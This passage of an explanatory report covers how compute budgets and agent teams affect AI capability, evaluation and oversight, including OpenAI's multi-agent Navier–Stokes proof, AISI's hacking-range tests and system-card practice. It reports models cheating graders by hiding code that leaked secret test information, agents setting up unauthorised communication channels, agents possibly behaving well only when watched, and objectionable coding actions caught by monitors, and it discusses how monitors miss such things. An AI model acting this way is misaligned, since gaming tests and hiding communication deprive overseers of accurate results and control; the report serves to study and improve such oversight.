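- A hybrid team has a lead agent and also lets the members talk to each other.

On financial analysis, a centralised team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. One agent could examine regulatory filings while others looked at different sources. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which succeeded 57% of the time. The independent teams succeeded 17% of the time. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up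 the recipe took a moment and every agent could already see the inventory. Coordination used up steps that the team needed for the work.

Teams tended to lower scores once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, though decentralised teams gained slightly on office tasks where single agents already solved 63%. The researchers' statistical model explained little more than a third of the variation in scores, but it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. They used models from 2025 and, on two of the six benchmarks, only 20 tasks, so the exact threshold may not apply to current models.

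In the study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Measured by the share of tasks they failed, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents. Both measures suggest that checking the agents' work limits how far their mistakes spread. The independent teams in this study had no such check, not even a vote, so their poor results are not evidence against voting.

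Coordination also takes more work as a team grows. In tests on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams, where agents spent more of their effort coordinating with each other.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used a team more than a thousand times that size to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations can break down, with a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaching speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

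The run combined parallel search with shared intermediate results. On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid motion stays smooth and others that it can break down. Agents could message others in their group. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result. It also used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through the run, OpenAI replaced the agents' model with a more fully trained version.

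The successful group grew to about 10,000 agents and found its proof 88 hours after the start. If all 10,000 had worked throughout, they would have used

10,000 × 88 hours = 880,000 hours, or about 100 agent-years

This is an upper estimate, because OpenAI added agents during the run. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 40 per agent per second on the same assumption. At that speed, a single agent would have needed a century to write them. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

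OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the model. If it has 100 billion active parameters, writing those tokens took 2.6 × 10²² operations, at 2 operations per parameter per token and not counting attention or the reading of messages. That is about 1/400 of the 10²⁵ operations needed to train such a model on 17 trillion tokens.

The run shows what such a team can achieve, but OpenAI did not repeat it with a smaller team, so it is unclear how many agents were needed. The agents may also have built on earlier work. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the progress he and Levent Alpöge had made on the problem and had adopted their method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work.

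Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using agents that Anthropic organised around a shared plan. The work took 11 days, 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the platform. The platform recorded each statement and the others it depended on, so agents could prove different parts at the same time and reuse finished results. Anthropic found that the plan also reduced problems from agents forgetting earlier work. Agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked each other's. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and, according to Anthropic's technical report, otherwise commented on priorities and offered encouragement.

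Smaller models can also work this way. Google (2026) reports that agent teams using Gemini 3.7 Flash solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science over hours or days.

Because Lean checked both of the large proofs, people can trust them without reading what the agents wrote, though someone still has to confirm that the final statement and its definitions match what mathematicians mean. An agent team that manages a company's servers or investigates a security flaw has no such checker, and its intermediate actions can do harm before anyone judges the result.

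### What overseers have to read

Wang and colleagues argued that MoA makes a system easier to interpret because the models pass each other answers in ordinary language. That is reasonable for 13 answers to one question, but the Navier–Stokes group sent 2.7 million messages. At ten seconds each, reading them would take one person 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. The agents also wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so someone who read every message would still miss most of their reasoning.

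An overseer of a team therefore needs automated monitors that check the agents' final reports, the lead agent's instructions, the messages between agents, the files and plans they share, and the summaries that pass results from one group to another. The monitors must also track which agent wrote each item and who acted on it. Anthropic recorded every step of its research system's work because it often could not see why an agent had missed obvious information. It also monitors patterns in how agents make decisions and interact, without reading the contents of users' conversations.

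Some faults appear only when a monitor reads these records together. Suppose one agent reports that a set of files is probably safe to delete, but that it could not check the backups. The lead agent shortens this to "safe to delete", and a third agent deletes the files. The first agent's report was honest, the lead agent's summary was slightly careless, and the third agent followed its instructions. A monitor that reads each agent's work separately may find nothing seriously wrong. Different agents can also carry out steps that look harmless individually but together make up a harmful project.

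Messages can also carry instructions that nobody with authority approved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which an agent passes if it discovers a message board but does not follow unauthorised instructions posted there. OpenAI also examines the reasoning of agents that pass, to check whether they behaved well only because they thought someone was testing or monitoring them.

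Agents may also communicate in ways their developers never intended. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, experimental agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity research set up unauthorised communication channels in July 2026 (described in a later section). Overseers who monitor only the official channel will miss such messages, so they also have to watch any files, websites or services where agents could leave each other information.

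A large team also makes rare behaviour much more likely to appear. In a simulation, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra continue 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, and OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of the continuations for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. At that rate, if 10,000 agents each did one such task, about six would take such an action. This is not an estimate for the Navier–Stokes run, which used another model on a different job. In a team, one agent's error or bad idea can also spread to others, and Wolf's experiments show how much a single misleading member can change the result.

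OpenAI now automatically monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use, both internally and for customers. The monitor reads the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, though its view of that reasoning is becoming less reliable, as a later section explains. Such monitors are language models, so the problem of correlated errors applies to them too. If a monitor comes from the same developer as the agents and was trained on similar data, it may miss the same dangers they do, and running more copies of it will not help.

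## Testing models at many budgets: the AI Security Institute's experiments

Before a model's release, its developer and outside testers test whether it can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a company's network. They give it tasks and usually stop each run after a set time or number of tokens. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may only have reached the limit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that the limit hardly changes the result on some tests but changes it a great deal on others, including AISI's hacking tests.

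### Twelve models and up to 100 million tokens

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than testers usually allow. Their main experiment tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Two were Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, the tests of command-line work and software repair described earlier. The other tasks were 12 advanced mathematics problems from FrontierMath, 100 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 100 medical conversations from HealthBench, where a language model grades the answers against doctors' criteria.

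The study also draws on AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests, which bring the total to 12 models. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text. Five attempted The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). Completing it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database.

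The limit for a single attempt ranged from 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. These limits count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, so agents use them up quickly. An agent with a history of 65,000 tokens reprocesses all of it at every step, so it uses 10 million tokens in about 150 steps.

Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two feedback conditions. The setup was simple:

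- Compaction: when the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary, which replaced the earlier part.
- Resubmission: the model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. A second model ended the attempt if three answers in a row meant the same thing.
- Feedback: in half of the attempts, the software told the model whether each answer was right and stopped at the first fully correct one. In the other half, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer.

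The cybersecurity tests always gave feedback. More elaborate scaffolds might have raised the scores further, so McFadyen and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound.

### The cumulative success curve

For each attempt, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. They could then work out the success rate for any smaller budget:

success at budget t = attempts with a correct answer by token t / all attempts

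Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Three succeed, after 400,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the other two fail. Its success rate is 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. One set of long runs therefore gives the success rate at every smaller budget too, provided the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. AISI calls a plot of success rate against budget a capability curve. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

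The curve can never fall, because a later wrong answer does not cancel an earlier right one. This overstates the success of models that get no feedback, since they may replace a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. Within each attempt, the curve measures something like coverage, and the user still has to pick out the right answer. A small pilot suggested that another language model could often do this on some of the benchmarks.

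### Gains beyond the customary limits

Published tests on these benchmarks use very different amounts of compute. The table shows how much the average score rose when McFadyen and colleagues went beyond the customary limits. The last column gives the average gain for each tenfold increase in the limit.

| Benchmark | Customary limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
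|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench looks negligible because the new limit was only 37% higher than the customary one. Per tenfold increase in the limit, the score rose nearly as fast as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because each of the 12 problems is worth about eight points and the gains varied widely between models.

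On HealthBench, raising the token limit about 600-fold made almost no difference. However, the models left most of those tokens unused, because nearly every attempt ended when the model kept giving the same answer. This simple setup did little to keep the models working, so the result doesn't show whether a better one could make good use of millions of tokens on a medical question.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering (Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro) by about 25%. This is compatible with the figures above because the two results cover different token ranges. Terminal-Bench limits its tasks by time, from ten minutes to more than three hours, which McFadyen and colleagues converted to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens. Their gain of 1.3 points starts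 from the top of that range, while AISI's 25% gain starts from near the bottom. On SWE-Bench Pro, the customary budget of 16 million tokens is above the post's whole range.

The 25% is also probably a relative gain. A rise from 52% to 65%, for example, is a relative gain of 25% but a gain of 13 percentage points. The post gives 22% for mathematics and academic questions, where the paper found average gains of less than 12 points, so the 22% can't be in points if both used the same runs.

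A tester who stops Terminal-Bench at 1 million tokens therefore misses a good deal, while one who stops at 7 million misses little. Readers often can't tell what limit a tester used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 model reports, papers and leaderboards that gave scores on these benchmarks, and 42 did not state a token limit.

Large budgets helped most consistently on hacking tasks. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and AISI says models solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. On The Last Ones, two of the five models' curves flattened, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, stopped making progress early in the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps. A tester therefore needs to know how far a model got to interpret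 a flat curve.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves harder tasks, because it succeeds more consistently, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model solves at least twice, so a single lucky success doesn't count. *Reliability* is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and *efficiency* is how many output tokens those successes take.

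Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. They were also more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench, and used fewer tokens on every benchmark except FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Comparing token use can be unfair to newer models because they solve harder tasks, which take more work, but the pattern was similar on the tasks that every model could solve.

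These are averages, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

A safety test should establish reach first. If a model's attack succeeds one time in five, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of at least one success. Reliability matters more when a failed attempt alerts the victim. Efficiency determines how many people can afford the attack.

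### Feedback that a real user may not have

Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on every benchmark in the main experiment. The gains ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, most of the gain depended on feedback. Further answers added 25 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and 9 points when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

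How realistic this feedback is depends on the task. A model used for hacking or programming would get similar feedback, because a hacker can see whether an attack has worked and a programmer can run tests. A chatbot user who asks an obscure question about ancient languages has nobody to confirm the right answer. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model with feedback could have guessed until it found the right option. On the remaining questions, the score with feedback measures what a model can achieve when someone who already knows the answer tells it whether it is right. Testers would do better to withhold feedback when they estimate the danger from a model that gives laboratory instructions, since a real user might need weeks to discover a mistake.

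Repeated submission also gives a model a chance to exploit the grader. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to check how a model succeeded before they credit it with an ability, which takes a lot of reading when a run is 50 million tokens long.

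McFadyen and colleagues also used the same data to estimate the effect of splitting the budget of one long attempt across ten separate attempts. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting raised scores by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only about 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting, and the three newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. Testing with many short runs is therefore likely to underrate the newest models on the longest tasks.

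### How the budget changes a time horizon

Researchers often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds at a chosen rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. For its hacking tasks, AISI fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 80%. To get the horizon for a smaller token budget, it counts an attempt as a failure if the model needed more tokens than that to reach the solution.

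AISI estimates that the best recent models have a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours, or nearly two working days, with 50 million. Using 20 times as many tokens lengthens the horizon about sevenfold, so a test run only at the smaller budget would understate what these models can do.

Small budgets shorten the horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the cheapest successful run on each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, and fitted the formula

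tokens needed = k × (human time)ᵃ

where k is a constant and a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. A fixed limit thus cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The fitted exponent may be too low because the data include only tasks that some agent solved, which leaves out long tasks that would have needed more tokens than the limit allowed. In AISI's own rough examples, token use rises faster than the formula predicts, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. The horizon also grew more slowly than the formula predicts. With an exponent of 1 or less, 20 times the tokens should have been enough for tasks at least 20 times as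 long, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. Either long tasks need more tokens than the formula implies, or models also fail at them for other reasons.

The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI had estimated from tests with 2.5 million tokens that the horizon on hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold a year instead of sixfold. A government that planned its defences around the slower trend could have them ready far too late.

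The trend is steeper at large budgets because newer models gain more from extra tokens, possibly through the compute extrapolation described earlier.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, shows what such a curve can look like for a single attack. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, which is weakly defended, and it has no planted route for the attacker to find, as that range does. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models are able to do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

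Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours. The two models were equally capable and reliable on this task, but the newer one was about two and a half times as efficient.

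Because $168 is the median, a tester who had stopped GPT-6.2 Astra there would have recorded success in only about half of its runs. A limit of $50 would have made nearly all of them look like failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI acknowledges this possibility, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

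Thesis9 also describes how the range differed from a real company. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no real users or cloud systems. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. Zero Energy had automated defences, but no security team was watching. The lack of a security team matters particularly for inference-time compute, because an agent that spends 15 hours forming and testing ideas about a network may leave many traces, and on a real network each further attempt could give it away. In a range without active defenders, further attempts only cost more money.

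### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

Testers would save a lot if short runs could predict the results of long ones. FrontierML, a test of machine-learning research from the company Induction Labs, offers some evidence that they can. It gives agents 12 hours and a fixed sum to spend on computing and data. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 on a $10 budget, 52.4 on $50 and 58.8 on $200. With budgets plotted on a logarithmic axis, a straight line through the first two scores predicts 58.4 for the third. But this result covers only one model over a twentyfold range of budgets, and agents could spend the money on training other models as well as on inference. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro rose only from 25.5 to 29.6 between $10 and $200, about a third of Claude's slope, so testers can't use one model's curve to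 predict another's.

Results at larger budgets are harder to project when success comes only at the end of a long task. Every run of The Last Ones below 30 million tokens failed to complete the attack, so extrapolating from those success rates would predict failure at larger budgets too. Counting completed steps helps, because a model that gets further with each increase in budget is probably not at its limit. It may still get stuck at a later step that needs a skill it doesn't have. The method for predicting the results of repeated sampling from the spread of success rates doesn't solve this, because it applies to independent attempts and not to one attempt that builds on its own earlier work.

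AISI lists how to predict the results of runs with large budgets from runs with small ones as an open question, and is developing methods to do so. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether increasing the budget has stopped expanding what a model can do.

Testers can also save compute by repeating tests less often. *Knowing When to Stop*, by Pilditch, introduces a program that keeps running the tasks whose results are uncertain and stops once the estimates are precise or stable enough. In a typical evaluation of 200 tasks with ten runs each, it removed between 57% and 97% of the 2,000 runs, and the paper reports equivalent overall conclusions. The program cannot show what would have happened in a longer run, but testers could use the saved compute for some long runs.

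### What a safety test has to establish

A low score used to be reasonable evidence that a model could not carry out some attack. Now a developer also has to show that the score would stay low at any budget an attacker might plausibly have. This means raising the budget until the score stops improving, then checking that the plateau reflects the model's own limits rather than a timeout, a poor summary of earlier work or a rule against repeated answers. If the score is still rising when testing ends, the developer can conclude only that the attack needs a larger budget than the test used.

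The developer also has to allow for falling prices, since at Ord's rate an attack that costs $16,000 today would cost $1,000 in two years. Part of that fall comes from better models, so the cost of using one particular model may fall more slowly. The low-budget end of the curve also matters because it shows what people with little money can already do. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to publish the whole curve, state their rules on feedback and resubmission, and compare models at equal budgets. The next section covers related recommendations from Noam Brown.

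All this takes money and time. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost only about $2,000 at the median price. But AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the range, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. New test material can also be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), the head of the testing company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. His company would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where governments also bid.

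Time may be the tighter limit. Some testers told Axios that developers now give them days with a new model instead of weeks. Testers often share one connection with a cap on use, and developers give them access voluntarily. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of median length would have taken nearly eight days one after another, so AISI must have done many of them at the same time. In the same period, a tester limited to one run at a time could have finished about six, or only two with GPT-6 Astra, which took nearly 43 hours per run.

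## High-compute versions released without safety tests of their own

A company can sell the same model in versions that use different amounts of compute. OpenAI's Pro versions and Google's Deep Think modes spend much more compute on each answer than the ordinary versions do. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the two companies released five of these high-compute versions while relying mainly on safety tests of the ordinary version. Developers usually publish the results of such tests in a system card, a report released alongside the model.

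| Version | Released | Extra compute | Safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Same model as o3, set to think longer | o3 card |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 August 2025 | Parallel compute | GPT-5 card, with biology tests of Pro |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | December 2025 | Explores several hypotheses in parallel | Documents for Gemini 3 Pro |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Probably parallel compute | Card for the ordinary GPT-5.2 |
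| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Probably parallel compute | Card for GPT-5.4 Thinking |

OpenAI released o3-pro without its own system card, explaining in one sentence that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, objected that developers call these reports *system* cards because more than the model matters. He wanted OpenAI to say so if it had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results.

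OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 Pro as the ordinary reasoning model on a setting that uses parallel compute. OpenAI called the ordinary model's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro's and did not rerun the tests on Pro. These tests covered areas such as refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals).

OpenAI made an exception for dangerous knowledge of biology and ran those tests on Pro as well. It did so because the ordinary model was near OpenAI's "High" threshold, where a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that parallel compute could raise some scores further. The later card for GPT-5.5 also treats the ordinary version's results as "generally" strong proxies for Pro's.

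### An accidental test of GPT-5.2 Pro

The best-known criticism came from Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (SOTA means state of the art). They had meant to test GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, but Claude, which was helping them, ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead and spent $6,000. Pro did noticeably better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, Pro without tools did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools, even though Anthropic released Opus 4.6 eight weeks later. When they looked for OpenAI's own safety results for Pro, they found none.

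They then noticed the same gap for GPT-5.4 Pro, which they thought was probably the best system in the world for several risky kinds of work. It scored 83.3% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Opus 4.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, it led both rivals when the models had tools but came second to Gemini without them.

These scores compare Pro with its rivals, not with GPT-5.4 Thinking, so they do not show how much the extra compute added. The accidental LAB-Bench run is more relevant, but Mahajan's post gives no GPT-5.2 Thinking score for comparison.

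After readers pointed out the earlier cases, the two critics added a correction accepting that the practice went back at least to o3-pro and that Pro was probably a scaffold around the ordinary model. Their main objection remained that people use the whole system, which is more capable than the ordinary model. OpenAI evidently agrees that Pro is more capable, since it lists Pro separately and charges much more for it.

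They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous content apply to it too. They worried more about the precedent, and about researchers misjudging how close dangerous capabilities were.

### When the ordinary version is a good proxy

Whether a refusal test carries over to Pro depends on how Pro chooses among its attempts. GPT-5's ordinary reasoning model responded safely to 99.5% of a set of jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime. Suppose that Pro writes ten answers to each prompt (OpenAI has not published the number), and that each answer independently has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe. The chance that at least one of the ten is unsafe is

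1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%

If the selection step ignores safety, the user still gets an unsafe answer 0.5% of the time, so the proxy is exact. If it prefers any answer that attempts the task over a refusal, the rate could approach 4.9%. If it rejects unsafe answers, the rate falls almost to zero. The failures may also come from a few prompts that produce an unsafe answer every time, in which case extra attempts change nothing. A developer can find out which case applies by running the refusal tests on Pro, which takes little compute compared with most capability tests.

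The proxy can also fail because longer reasoning changes behaviour, as described earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI suspects that one cause is the model's greater persistence at the highest effort settings, which OpenAI's staff use widely.

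For dangerous capabilities, the extra compute matters most if it raises a model's score past a safety threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60%, Pro uses ten times the compute, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points. If the ordinary version scores 50%, Pro will score about 56% and stay below the threshold. If the ordinary version scores 55%, Pro will probably cross it. OpenAI's exception for biology in GPT-5 followed this reasoning, but a developer can apply it reliably only after measuring how fast scores rise with compute on the relevant test. AISI's average gains ranged from almost nothing to about 12 points, depending on the benchmark. Those gains came from longer attempts, so the gain from parallel attempts could differ.

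Extra compute also matters less if the ordinary version has already crossed the threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in cybersecurity, so the only higher rating that tests of Pro could have produced was Critical. Four months later OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, with large amounts of compute and concluded that it was not Critical. GPT-5.4 Pro therefore almost certainly wasn't either. OpenAI's decision not to test it probably did no harm, but outsiders could not have known that in March.

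### Safe under any scaffold

OpenAI has not published a full defence of its practice. According to a commenter on the critics' post, OpenAI probably reasons that the safety checks on a model should establish that it is safe even if a malicious user builds a scaffold around it. If they do, OpenAI's own scaffold can't make the model dangerous.

This principle is sound, but a developer can rely on it only if it has tested the ordinary model with scaffolds at least as strong as Pro's, at budgets at least as large. A developer that tested the ordinary model only in single attempts has not shown that the model is safe with scaffolds, so it can't infer that Pro is safe.

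OpenAI's Noam Brown replied to the critics in June 2026 that outsiders could already buy the same capability by paying for more calls to the ordinary model. In Brown's view, the problem was that every model was tested at one low compute budget. A separate card for Pro would not fix this, because the ordinary model's card would still understate what a determined user could do with it, as would the card of any model that has no Pro version.

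Brown's argument is strongest for skilled attackers, who can write a scaffold in an afternoon. It is weaker for novices, the focus of OpenAI's High threshold in biology. Many of them would not know how to combine a hundred answers, but anyone with the right subscription can select Pro from a menu. A homemade scaffold also sends many similar requests, which could draw attention to the account, whereas Pro makes its extra attempts within a single request.

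The basic way for an outsider to imitate Pro is best-of-N, in which a model attempts a task several times and a language model picks the best attempt. In the study of effort settings described earlier, Sun and colleagues paid an average of $1.24 per task for GPT-5.6 Sol to complete certain software tasks at extra high effort. At that price, 16 attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost about $2,000, plus the cost of choosing among them. A small research group could afford that, and a criminal who needs only one task done would pay about $20.

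The copy would not be exact, because OpenAI hides the model's raw reasoning from customers. An outsider's selector sees only the final answers, while OpenAI's can in principle read the reasoning too. The commenter suggested asking the model to include a summary of its reasoning in each answer, which would recover some of the missing information. If a homemade version matched Pro's scores, it would confirm Brown's claim. If it scored lower, customers would be getting something from Pro that they could not easily build, and the case for testing Pro separately would be stronger.

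Mahajan's post proposes that one to three people at an existing organisation prepare a set of safety tests and run it whenever a company releases a major model without a substantial card. The set might begin with tests of biology, virology and attacks on cryptocurrency contracts, along with an automated search for misaligned behaviour. The post describes cost as the likely main obstacle. The team would also be testing after the release, too late for the results to affect the decision to go ahead.

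### Brown's three recommendations

Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that a single score hides trends in both capability and safety, particularly now that longer reasoning, scaffolds and teams of agents can keep raising performance. Brown makes three proposals:

- Testers should plot a model's performance against the compute it used.
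- Benchmark designers should update their tests to allow for realistic high-compute use.
- AI companies should do the same with their preparedness frameworks, the rules that set out which capabilities require which safeguards.

The last is the hardest to carry out, because a curve does not show where to set the threshold. Whether a model that can complete an attack for $100,000 but not for $1,000 has crossed it depends on who the attacker is and whether the price will fall to $1,000 before defenders are ready. "Realistic" needs a specific definition for each threat, because a lone novice may have a few hundred dollars, a criminal group may have millions, and a state can spend as much as an AI company.

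### The system cards of July to November 2026

A month after Brown's reply, OpenAI adopted the first proposal for many of its capability tests. The GPT-5.6 card shows how scores change with reasoning effort instead of giving one number. On ExploitGym, where models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI plotted success against output tokens, with time limits of two and six hours. It still ran some tests of the model's behaviour at a single effort setting.

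OpenAI also used what it calls high test-time-compute setups to check whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Sol investigated browsers and other widely used, well-defended software for several days, pursuing many lines of inquiry in parallel. A separate verifier checked whether each apparent flaw was real and serious. Sol found promising flaws and gained partial control over some programs, but it never produced a complete attack.

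OpenAI says Sol searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved deeper work. If so, improving the model would have helped more than running more copies of it. But OpenAI also describes its results as a lower bound, so to conclude that Sol was not Critical, it had to assume that attackers could not elicit much more from Sol than its own testers did. Readers can't easily judge that assumption because the card doesn't give a token count or cost for these runs. The card's text also doesn't mention a Pro version or a multi-agent mode.

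In September, OpenAI included a team of agents in its test of GPT-6 Astra. Its experts ran Astra in Codex at the "Ultra" effort setting with up to 64 subagents. They gave it a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools, then intervened only for safety and to check results.

Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

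A tester who stopped the browser test after a day would have recorded a failure. If all 64 subagents had worked for the full 41 hours, that would be about 2,600 agent-hours, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tokens they used. The same card doesn't describe a comparable team for the biology tests, though one might also help with planning and troubleshooting a long experiment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra, but not the smaller Sol, High in AI self-improvement, a category that covers the ability to speed up AI research.

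These ratings apply to a model whatever its compute budget, so the difference between Astra and Sol is hard to interpret. If Sol could match Astra's research ability with ten times the compute, a company with plenty of chips could get from Sol the capability that OpenAI thinks warrants extra safeguards in Astra. If Sol's ability levels off below the threshold as compute increases, the separate ratings make sense.

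### Safety frameworks without budgets

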